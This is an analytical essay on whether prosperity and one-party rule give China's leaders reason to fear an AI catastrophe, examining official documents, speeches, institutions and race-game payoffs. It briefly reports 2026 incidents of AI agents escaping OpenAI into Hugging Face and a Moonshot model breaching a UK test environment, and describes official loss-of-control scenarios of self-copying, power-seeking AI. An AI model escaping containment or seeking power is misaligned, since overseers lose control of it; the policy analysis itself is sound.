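# Do China's Leaders Have Reason to Fear an AI Catastrophe? Economic Stability and the Motives Behind Chinese AI Policy

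## What would it mean for China's leaders to fear an AI catastrophe?

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled China since 1949, counts on AI for economic growth and national strength, but its leaders also say publicly that AI must remain under human control. Analysts disagree about how seriously to take that statement. Some argue that the leaders have strong reasons to fear an AI disaster, because they stay in power by delivering prosperity and keeping order, and a large enough disaster would end both. Others think that Chinese officials who talk about AI safety mostly have in mind censorship or rivalry with the United States.

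Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of words. "Fear" and "catastrophe" can each mean several things, and the Chinese word for "safety" has a broader meaning than the English one.

### Catastrophe, loss of control and more familiar harms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a state or human extinction. One source of this risk is misuse, where the system does what its user wants. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to design a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions that would have to coincide for this to happen. The system would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to do so, and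 people would have to deploy it where it had the chance.

People can also lose control of AI without the AI resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people cede control passively, as they might by handing over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. This slower loss of control is relevant to China, whose government wants AI in most of its key sectors by 2030.

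Not every loss of control would be a catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, sort scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Two events in 2026 probably belong near the low end of that scale. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) escaped from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test environment. Reuters described both in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in The Straits Times.

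Experts disagree about whether anything near the top of the scale could happen. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch a dangerous system in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found such scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommended that governments keep watching for the factors that could produce them. Since many specialists doubt the danger, a Chinese leader who doubts it need not be ignorant or cynical.

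Chinese officials more often name other harms: forbidden content, fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. According to the Bloomberg account in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen put "hostile forces" spreading rumours and division at the top of the list, and also described AI that finds and exploits flaws in critical computer systems. A leader could fear all of this without ever having considered an AI system that nobody can switch off. These harms can overlap with catastrophe, since a cyberattack on power and water supplies could kill on a large scale. But the fall of the Communist Party would be a catastrophe for the Party and not necessarily for anyone else, and it is easy to confuse the two kinds of catastrophe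 when asking what its leaders fear.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), offers engineers a rough test for telling them apart. Safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a bend has a safety problem. If a hacker takes over the steering, that is a security problem, which may then cause a safety problem. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a turn towards national security and crime, but in ordinary Chinese both names could use the same word.

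Both translations of *anquan* appear on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of China's main official guidance on AI risks. TC260 is a national standards committee that drafted the guidance under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. *Anquan* is translated as "safety" in the document's English title and as "security" in the committee's name, which includes "Cybersecurity".

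The same thing happens to a stock phrase officials have used for years, that AI must be *anquan* and "controllable", because *anquan* is translated as both "safe" and "secure". In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", in the English text carried by ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In late November an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, used "secure and controllable". An English reader will take Guo's version as a promise that AI will not hurt people or escape their control. The newspaper's version sounds more like a promise that foreign powers will not be able to break into China's AI or cut off its supply. For years the second reading was the better one. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on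 AI Safety Are Changing*, judged from the context that senior leaders who used the phrase meant national security and sovereign control.

Context is usually the only way to tell what China's leaders mean by AI "safety". In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's top officials called, in the official translation, for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The call appeared in a passage on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while AI-generated content came up in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though it remained unclear which ones.

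Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) applies the same method to a different text and reaches a different answer. CAC standards issued in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan* require developers to test their models against 31 risks, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Colville warns Western readers against seeing this as agreement on AI safety. His warning is fair for those standards, and Sheehan's reading is fair for the plenum, because *anquan* means different things in the two documents. Officials sometimes name the harm directly, however. Framework 3.0 refers to "catastrophic risks" from AI and to AI escaping human control, and neither phrase can mean censorship, however *anquan* is translated.

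### Who decides

The Party holds final authority. Xi Jinping is its general secretary as well as China's president, and he chairs the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that settles the most important questions in private. Xi wants China to lead in AI. Arcesati and Creemers recount in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that he has presented the industrial revolution AI is driving as China's chance to overtake the countries now ahead of it.

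The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leaders' aims into plans for the ministries. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI use across the economy, government and daily life. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) gives the targets as 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, wants AI to drive growth and worries about rules that might scare off business.

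The CAC mainly wants to control what people in China read, watch and now ask chatbots. It has written most of the binding rules on AI, which makes it the most powerful regulator in the field. The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence and spying, wants to stop foreign powers from using AI against the Party. One of its worries, as summarised by the translator David Cowhig (2026), is that an adversary could mass-produce machine-written opinion because it is cheap and sounds human.

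These bodies compete, and the balance between them shifts. When the government issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, the CAC signed first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat that order as a measure of power, since budgets and careers follow from it, and they take the NDRC's place as a sign that economic recovery had moved up the agenda. Beijing's apparent view of AI therefore depends partly on which ministry wrote the policy.

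Preventing a runaway AI is not the main job of any of these bodies. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It brings experts together but does not have the standing of a ministry.

### Why the economy matters to the Party's hold on power

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so they need another basis for their claim to rule. One is what political scientists call performance legitimacy, which comes from delivering results, above all rising living standards. Scanlon describes it as an unspoken bargain in which citizens accept single-party rule in return for higher living standards and economic opportunity.

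The bargain dates from 1978, when China under Deng Xiaoping began the market reforms and opening to trade known as "reform and opening". Mao Zedong had died two years earlier, leaving the country poor and worn out by political campaigns. Over the next decades the Party let farming families work their own plots and sell part of the crop, allowed private business, set up coastal zones for foreign investors and took China into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Incomes rose enormously. The Party kept its monopoly on power throughout, and could now justify it by pointing to prosperity as well as revolution.

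A bargain of this kind makes rulers watch the public mood closely. Scanlon cites field experiments in which local governments in China answered 36 percent of queries, compared with 22 percent in the United States, and attributes this responsiveness partly to fear of strikes and protests. Besides prosperity, the Party relies on national pride, censorship and the police, and it has survived years of slow growth before. Creemers sees two priorities in Chinese writing on AI, guarding against threats to "regime integrity" and transforming the country's model of growth.

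### Incentive, belief and priority

Suppose a woman owns a house on a flood plain. A flood would ruin her, so she has good reason to fear one. But she may not believe the river could ever rise that high. Even if she does, she may decide that a flood wall costs too much.

Claims about China's leaders and AI involve three separate questions. We can ask whether a catastrophe would hurt the leaders (incentive), whether they think one could happen (belief), and what they would give up to prevent it (priority). The Party's need for prosperity is relevant only to incentive, so using it to forecast Chinese policy also requires evidence about the leaders' beliefs and priorities.

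Leaders can also believe in the risk to different degrees. Reuters reported in September 2026 (in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*) that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. Someone with that view accepts that control could fail but expects that it won't. Chinese policy advisers also like to repeat a Party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A leader who accepts that saying could sincerely believe in catastrophic AI risk and still give priority to developing AI.

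### Judging motives from outside

The Standing Committee does not publish its debates, and Chinese journalists cannot freely report on them. Even specialists hedge, as Sheehan does in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* by adding "as best as we can tell" to the claim that the fear of unemployment extends to high-level officials. Outsiders therefore have to infer motives from what leaders say and do, and some kinds of evidence are much better than others.

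Speeches and declarations are the weakest evidence because they require so little of a government. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan points out that the declaration imposed no new requirements, and that Beijing had another good reason to sign, which was to keep its seat in international talks. Official wording can still be informative when it changes. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* compared the official summary of a 2025 Politburo study session with earlier texts and found that the government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI for the first time. The intended audience also matters, because statements meant for China's own bureaucracy are less likely to be diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded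 that the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework was mainly for Chinese readers, partly because officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week.

Experts' access to leaders is somewhat better evidence. Academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* stresses that policy in China does not all come from Xi. When scientists who worry about loss of control brief the Politburo or get official backing for a body such as CnAISDA, the leaders have at least had the chance to hear the argument, though they may not have been persuaded. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats CnAISDA as a critical piece of evidence on China's safety debate.

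Binding rules are stronger evidence of fear, since companies must spend money and officials must spend time on them, but their purpose matters. Sheehan and Singer find that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, whereas the framework that discusses loss of control is only guidance. A rule can also help with a danger that its drafters never considered. For example, the CAC built its register of algorithms to police content, but the state can also use it to see which AI services exist.

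Enforcement is even better evidence of what a regulator cares about, because a rule that nobody enforces is little more than a speech. Singer and Sheehan cite a 2022 regulation that required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which is too vague to enforce. By contrast, they report that CAC teams have audited chatbots to see how they handle politically sensitive questions.

The best evidence that China's leaders fear an AI catastrophe is a sacrifice they would not make without that fear. Economists call such an act a costly signal. If a used-car dealer says that a car runs well, the buyer learns nothing, since a dealer selling a wreck would say the same. But a promise to pay for all repairs for two years is evidence that the car is sound, because keeping that promise on a wreck would be ruinous.

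Governments send such signals too. In 2021 Beijing banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. No government does that merely to look concerned, but Beijing's motive is harder to identify. Singer and Sheehan see a willingness to put ideological control ahead of short-term economic cost, while officials at the time spoke of the burden on pupils and parents. It is just as hard to interpret a government that has given up nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may not believe in the danger, or it may believe in it and think that there is still time.

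## Why might prosperity and one-party rule give them reason to fear it?

Hardly anyone outside the Standing Committee knows what its members believe about AI, but it is easier to work out what they stand to lose. There are two arguments that they should fear an AI catastrophe. The first is that the Party has kept power by making people richer, and a catastrophe would undo those gains. The second is that an AI nobody can control would end the Party's control of China, even if it never harmed anyone.

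### Two versions of the argument

The prosperity version has four steps:

1. The Party's claim to rule rests largely on the rise in living standards since 1978.
2. Living standards can keep rising only in a stable economy, and that economy depends more and more on advanced technology.
3. An AI catastrophe would destroy both the economy and public order.
4. The Party would then probably lose power, so its leaders have a strong selfish reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

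Nobody seems to have set out all four steps in print, so this version combines claims that different people have made separately. *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit*, a May 2026 opinion article in The Western Journal, comes fairly close. It argues that the Party doesn't want superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything) because it is devoted to order and to ending poverty. But the article appeared in a partisan American outlet and offers little evidence, and it also says that China's leaders fear they need superintelligence to compete.

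The control version is shorter, and well-known people have stated it outright:

1. China's leaders want to stay in charge of China.
2. A superintelligence that people could not control would leave no government in charge.
3. So China's leaders have a reason not to build one, and to stop Chinese companies from building one.

These arguments cover different disasters. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed tens of millions of people, the economy would collapse but no machine would have taken over, so only the prosperity argument would apply. If a superintelligence ran China extremely well and incomes doubled, but the Party could not switch the system off, someone who cared only about prosperity would be delighted, while the Party's leaders would have lost power.

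### How much does the Party depend on prosperity?

China's leaders take credit for both prosperity and order, and an AI catastrophe would threaten both. In a November 2021 resolution on the Party's history, they said the Party had treated economic development as "the central task" since reform and opening and had brought about "a miracle of rapid growth", according to the English text in China Daily's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2021). The resolution also describes the aim of the reform era as lifting people out of poverty and making them prosperous "in the shortest time possible". In October 2025, a Party plenum promised to add to "the miracles of rapid economic growth and long-term social stability", in the translation published by the Beijing Municipal Government.

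The party's praise for its own record does not show that people obey it because of that record. But the argument is about the leaders' motives, which depend more on what they believe keeps them in power than on what actually does.

Their theory does not put growth before everything. The 2021 resolution also criticises "undue emphasis on the rate and scale of growth" in some places and industries, and Xi has at times accepted large economic losses for the sake of security. In June 2022, after lockdowns against the Omicron variant had shut down much of Shanghai, he said it was better to hurt the economy for a while than to harm people's lives and health, according to China Daily's *Xi: Dynamic zero-COVID policy works*. Experts already expected China to struggle to reach its growth target of about 5.5 percent, and the World Bank had cut its forecast to 4.3 percent, according to Hong Kong Free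 Press' *China must stick unswervingly to its zero-Covid strategy, says leader Xi Jinping* (2022).

This counts against the claim that the Party depends on growth alone, but it supports the argument as a whole. Leaders who will give up growth to fight a danger they take seriously could in principle do the same for AI. The comparison is limited, because COVID had already killed millions of people worldwide by 2022, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast.

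### What reform taught officials about disruption

The claim that prosperity needs stability is weaker. Since 1980, Chinese people have grown richer amid almost constant upheaval. Sheehan notes that cities gained 600 million residents between 1985 and 2020, and that state-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001. China's GDP per head rose 25-fold over the four decades to 2020, while America's doubled.

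Sheehan thinks officials learned from this that as long as the economy keeps growing, the great majority of people end up much better off, and the lost jobs and social disruption mostly resolve themselves. A typical senior leader is about 60 and has seen this happen throughout adulthood. This is Sheehan's guess about why officials worried so little about AI and jobs until about 2024, and he believes their confidence has since weakened. If he is right, China's leaders came to AI having learned that disruption is worthwhile, which is nearly the opposite of the premise of the prosperity version.

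Not everyone benefited. An essay in Asterisk, an American magazine, describes the same years in the north-east, the old centre of Chinese heavy industry. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, 80 percent of the main industrial companies had stopped production by the late 1990s, and half of the district's 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs. Meanwhile, output in the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold in ten years. The Party stayed in power throughout. A leader who remembers this could reasonably conclude that one-party rule can survive a regional economic disaster if other regions are booming.

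Applying this lesson to catastrophic AI risk would be a mistake. Growth can make up for layoffs, at least for the country as a whole, and a government can slow a reform that is going wrong or compensate the losers. Nothing makes up for human extinction, and a government cannot change course once it has lost control. But people often apply a lesson to cases it doesn't fit, and forty years of successful gambles could easily make leaders too confident about the next one.

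According to the *Asterisk* essay, slowing down was also never an option for China's policymakers, because "those who fall behind get beaten". Stalin said this in 1931, Mao adapted it in 1956, and it has been common in Chinese policy discussions ever since. Every Chinese student learns how the Qing, the last imperial dynasty, missed the industrial revolution and then lost to industrialized foreign powers. For people who grew up with that story, technological backwardness is itself a kind of catastrophe, one that China has already experienced.

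The claim that the economy depends on technology holds up much better. Chinese people without mobile payments already have trouble paying in most shops, and the AI Plus plan would make the economy depend on AI too. The more work AI does, the more damage a serious failure could cause. But the same dependence makes AI harder to give up. An analysis in The Wire China describes AI adoption as a way for China to move beyond its old model of low-cost exports. The analyst Rebecca Arcesati went further in her October 2025 introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng. She attributed to Xi a "messianic belief" that AI can fix all of the country's problems. If she is right, the need for prosperity gives Xi a reason to fear AI disasters and what seems a stronger reason to press ahead.

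### Would a catastrophe bring the Party down?

China's leaders have reason to fear the most extreme AI catastrophe, because the Communist Party would not survive if AI killed nearly everyone. But every other ruler has the same reason, whether they depend on growth, elections or an army, and the American president would lose just as much as Xi.

The Party's special position matters more in disasters that the country survives. Suppose runaway AI agents shut down power grids and payment systems across China for a month, and many thousands of people died. In a democracy, voters would probably throw out the government, and the losing party could hope to return at a later election. The Chinese Communist Party has no such way to lose office and recover. Its leaders also cannot easily blame a previous government, because the Party has ruled since 1949. They might well have more to lose personally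 than elected politicians would.

Even then, the Party might survive. Emergencies give governments a reason to expand surveillance and censorship, and frightened people sometimes rally round whoever is in charge. If the AI at fault were American, Beijing could also blame Washington. It is therefore rather uncertain whether the smaller disasters, where one-party rule makes a difference, would bring down the Party, though the worst ones almost certainly would.

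### The fear of being replaced by a machine

The best-known evidence for the control version is a story told by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk flew to Beijing on 30 May 2023. According to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), he met the foreign minister that day and the commerce and technology ministers the next. Reuters reported that he also met Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who ranks sixth in the Party, but neither Musk nor the government had announced that meeting.

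In July, Musk said in a live audio discussion on Twitter that much of his talks in Beijing had been about AI safety, and that he had warned the leadership that a superintelligence could take the Party's place. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said, according to *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. Musk thought Chinese officials had taken the warning seriously and were now acting on it. He also said Beijing was interested in an international framework for AI, as Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*.

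Max Tegmark draws a bolder conclusion. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in developing advanced AI. He told CNBC in late 2024 that China would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can outsmart humans) "even if the U.S. didn't exist", because its leaders want to stay in control. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reprints the interview. Tegmark also told a more dramatic version of Musk's story, in which officials reacted very strongly and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

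The timeline does not support the idea that Musk frightened China's leaders into regulating AI. The CAC published its final rules on generative AI in mid-July, about six weeks after his visit, but it had released a draft in April 2023, before he arrived, and had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021. The final generative AI rules were also much weaker than the draft, whereas one would expect them to have become stricter if Musk had frightened the leaders. Sheehan links the weakening to a change in the leaders' priorities after the release of ChatGPT, from controlling AI to catching up.

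The rest of the story is hard to check because it relies on Musk's word. Officials hosting a major foreign investor also tend to be polite about the investor's ideas. Musk admitted in the same discussion that he had "some vested interest in China", where Tesla has a large factory. At most, the story shows that some ministers, and perhaps one member of the Standing Committee, heard the argument in 2023.

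Few people dispute that China's leaders want to stay in charge, but it is less clear whether they expect advanced AI to be uncontrollable. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that people had once made similar predictions about the internet, and "they all proved to be false". She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a system of rules to limit what the technology may do at home.

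The internet is an imperfect comparison with superintelligence. It threatened the Party by helping citizens talk to one another, and the police can arrest citizens. A superintelligence that people could not control could, almost by definition, get around the rules Schaefer has in mind. But she has a point about how the Party behaves. When outsiders warned that a useful technology would weaken its rule, the Party adopted the technology and policed it.

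Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave Musk a similar answer during the Twitter discussion. He said that even if Chinese leaders took the warning to heart, it might not slow them down, and that Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". A leader who wants control has a reason to build AI if he expects it to obey, and a reason to avoid it only if he expects to lose control of it. The control version of the argument therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders expect, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that the state security minister's September warning did not mention extinction.

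A government like China's might also build a superintelligence but keep it confined. Craig Addison described this option in the South China Morning Post article *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, not long after China published its national AI plan in 2017. Addison pointed out that Chinese censors ban supernatural stories because such stories show powerful forces the Party cannot control, and argued that a superintelligence would be far harder to tolerate. But a confined system would be less useful than a rival's unconfined one, so a cautious country could still lose the race. Addison concluded that Beijing had to compete even at the risk of unleashing something it could not control.

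A decision by China not to build AGI might not be evidence of fear, because leaders who don't much want AGI would give up little by not building it. The Wire China analysis finds it unclear whether the top leaders see AGI as desirable, and they have not made it a national target.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

Both versions show that China's leaders could lose a great deal, but not how large a risk they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. That depends on what they would have without AI, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates.

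Suppose China's present prosperity, including the power that comes with it, is worth 100 to its leaders, success with advanced AI is worth 120, and catastrophe is worth 0. Ignoring other countries for now, if the chance of catastrophe is *p*, racing to develop advanced AI is worth (1 − *p*) × 120 on average, while not racing is worth 100. Racing is the better choice if *p* is below one in six, or about 17 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, racing is worth 108, and at 20 percent it is worth 96.

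Now suppose that the economy will decline without advanced AI, so that staying put is worth 80. Racing is then worthwhile up to a risk of 33 percent, because two-thirds of 120 is 80. The acceptable risk has doubled even though AI is no safer or more useful. This is a serious problem for the prosperity version, which treats the Party's need for growth as a source of caution. When growth is hard to get without AI, the same need makes a larger gamble look reasonable.

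The risk leaders should accept depends on how they value catastrophe and success, too. Leaders who also care about the people who would die might count a catastrophe as −100. With present prosperity back at 100, they should then accept a risk of at most about 9 percent. Leaders who think AI will solve nearly all of China's problems might count success as 200 and accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

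Leaders who race still have reason to make sacrifices for safety. If a testing rule cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, the value of racing rises from 108 to 114, so the rule is worth adopting if its drawbacks reduce that value by less than 6. A government can therefore have good reason to race and regulate at the same time, so a domestic safety rule is not by itself evidence that its leaders would slow down.

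### What changes when there is a rival?

China's best choice also depends on the United States. Suppose the United States will race whatever China does. If it races alone, there is a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys China as well. If there is no catastrophe, China falls behind and ends up with 70. The expected value of restraint is therefore 0.9 × 70, or 63. If China races too and keeps level, it ends up with 100 unless there is a catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice as long as the total risk from both countries is below 37 percent. Yet if both held back and the risk fell to zero, China would have 100 for certain.

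Restraint looks so poor here because it leaves China exposed to an American accident and weaker if none happens. Some people would say that 70 is far too generous a value for falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that nuclear weapons might not protect them. He wrote this to persuade Americans, but a Chinese general could make the same case. If falling behind is worth only 30, restraint is worth 27, and racing is the better choice as long as the total risk is below 73 percent.

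The choice also depends on how dangerous each country's project is. Suppose that the American and Chinese projects are equally risky and that each could fail independently of the other. With falling behind worth 70 again, these are the values to China:

| | 10% risk per project | 20% risk per project | 40% risk per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only China races | 108 | 96 | 72 |
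| Only the United States races | 63 | 56 | 42 |
| Both countries race | 81 | 64 | 36 |

At 10 percent, China does better by racing, whatever the United States does, but both countries would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. China would have reason to sign an agreement and also reason to cheat on it, since cheating would yield 108 rather than 100, so a deal would work only if each side could catch the other cheating.

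At a 20 percent risk per project, China no longer gains by cheating on an agreement. Its leaders would keep one as long as they trusted the Americans to do the same. Without an agreement they would still race, since their payoff would be 64 from racing and 56 from holding back. China does better to hold back regardless of what the United States does only when the risk per project exceeds 30 percent.

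The same table applies to Tegmark's claim. At a 20 percent risk, he would be right that China should avoid building AGI if the United States did not exist, because 96 is less than 100. But at that level of risk, American racing would be enough to make China race too. Tegmark thinks the danger is much greater. He calls the contest a "suicide race" and the hope of controlling AGI delusional. If an uncontrollable AGI is nearly certain to end in disaster, China should refuse to build one no matter what the Americans do. He expects each country first to restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and the two later to press the rest of the world to join them. That would require China's leaders to hold something close to his estimate of the risk, not just a general fear of catastrophe.

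A weak economy also makes agreement less attractive. If China declines to 80 without advanced AI, it also gets 80 when neither country races. At a risk of 10 percent per project, a race between the two is worth 81, so Beijing would have no reason to want a joint halt. It might still want a more modest agreement, such as one on shared safety tests, to make the race less dangerous without ending it.

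Real governments have more choices than racing or stopping, and nobody can measure these risks to the nearest 10 percent. But the example shows that fear can give China's leaders a reason to want an agreement without giving them a reason to hold back alone. So outsiders cannot conclude from China's pursuit of advanced AI that its leaders are unafraid. Musk behaved in much the same way in 2023, when he launched his own AI company, xAI. The same day, in the discussion where he described his warning to Beijing, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

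## What have Chinese leaders and official documents said about losing control of AI?

Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and in June 2026 an essay in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, still quoted his sentence in its opening lines. The phrase is poor evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, because every government wants its technology to be controllable. Descriptions of AI escaping human control are better evidence, and Chinese officials began giving them to large audiences in 2023.

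### An ambassador and a security commission

On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse" and that people should keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Both quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Zhang spoke unusually plainly, but an ambassador ranks far below the Standing Committee and reads out approved text, so the speech mainly shows what Beijing was willing to tell foreigners.

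Seven weeks earlier, a much more senior group had discussed AI in private. On 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party's top security body. The published summary told officials to "safeguard political security" and, in the same sentence, to improve the security governance of internet data and AI. It also told them to prepare for worst-case scenarios, but this referred to national security in general, and the summary did not mention machines escaping control. Musk landed in Beijing that day, so his warning to ministers is very unlikely to have been the reason AI was on the agenda.

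In October 2023, Xi presented the *Global AI Governance Initiative* to foreign governments at a forum in Beijing. The Cyberspace Administration of China's English text (2023) says that AI brings "unpredictable risks", that its governance "bears on the future of humanity", and that developers should make sure AI always remains under human control. That last phrase attracted a lot of attention when Xi used it in 2026, but a committee of experts under the science ministry had put it into a code of AI ethics in 2021.

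The July 2024 plenum, a domestic meeting, called for AI oversight without naming a particular danger. The call was in a list of reforms that the Party gave itself until 2029 to complete, so ministries had to act on it.

### The Framework and its sudden leap

Two months later, the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 gave a more specific description. It was the first Chinese document of its kind to set out a loss-of-control scenario, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that it might then compete with humans for control.

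The framework's placement of loss of control could easily make it look like an afterthought. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, explains that the drafters sorted the risks of using AI into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains. Loss of control came at the end, as the last of the ethical risks, just after a passage on how AI might unsettle jobs, family life and education.

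The September 2025 edition was harder to read that way. In its new version of the scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. This matters because Chinese regulators usually issue a draft, watch how companies respond and then tighten or loosen the rules. That approach works if a danger develops slowly enough to watch, but if a system could become much more capable almost overnight, regulators would need precautions in place beforehand.

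The drafters also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the principles meant to guide all AI governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle was intended to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

The Framework is guidance without the force of law, so companies can ignore it without penalty. Guidance still matters in China because the people who write technical standards use it to decide what to work on, and regulators borrow its language. In May 2026, for example, the CAC's joint guidelines on AI agents listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Framework's two editions are good evidence that officials responsible for AI took losing control of AI seriously enough to write it down, but weak evidence of what the leaders above them would do.

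### Davos, the Politburo and Shanghai

The next warning came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, who spoke on 21 January 2025 at the annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He said that if "reckless competition among countries" over AI continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", Chinese officials' term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted rules to make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" instead of a "Pandora's Box".

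Ding didn't say which dangers he meant. He blamed rivalry between countries, which suggests something worse than deepfakes, but he might have meant an arms race, a cyberwar or AI that nobody could stop. He was also promoting a remedy, rules negotiated through the United Nations, where China has a veto and the support of many countries.

Three months later Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Such sessions are aimed at the two dozen members in the room and the millions of officials who read the summary afterwards. The summary in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) is mostly a plan for catching up, with calls for self-reliance, for mobilising resources across the whole country and for putting useful applications first. But Xi also said at the session that AI brings China both opportunities and risks it has never encountered before. Zhang Xin quotes the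 Chinese sentence in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary in the Chinese edition of Global Times.

Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The inclusion of emergency response suggests concern about more than routine content control, but these measures would apply equally to a runaway AI agent, a failed power grid or a flood of fake videos. Zhang's list of risks starts with biased algorithms, misused data and lost privacy, and ends with "technology out of control".

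In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the Standing Committee, addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which both Chinese and foreign officials and executives attend. Li called for "a global AI governance framework that has broad consensus as soon as possible", and China proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. His remark is often included in lists of Chinese safety statements, but by itself it is about who should write the rules, and Li does not say in it whether AI could escape control.

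### Xi on human control

Xi himself spoke at the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had given the Politburo the same list of measures in 2025, but the summary from that year ended with the older wording that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, whereas in Shanghai he spoke explicitly of loss of control.

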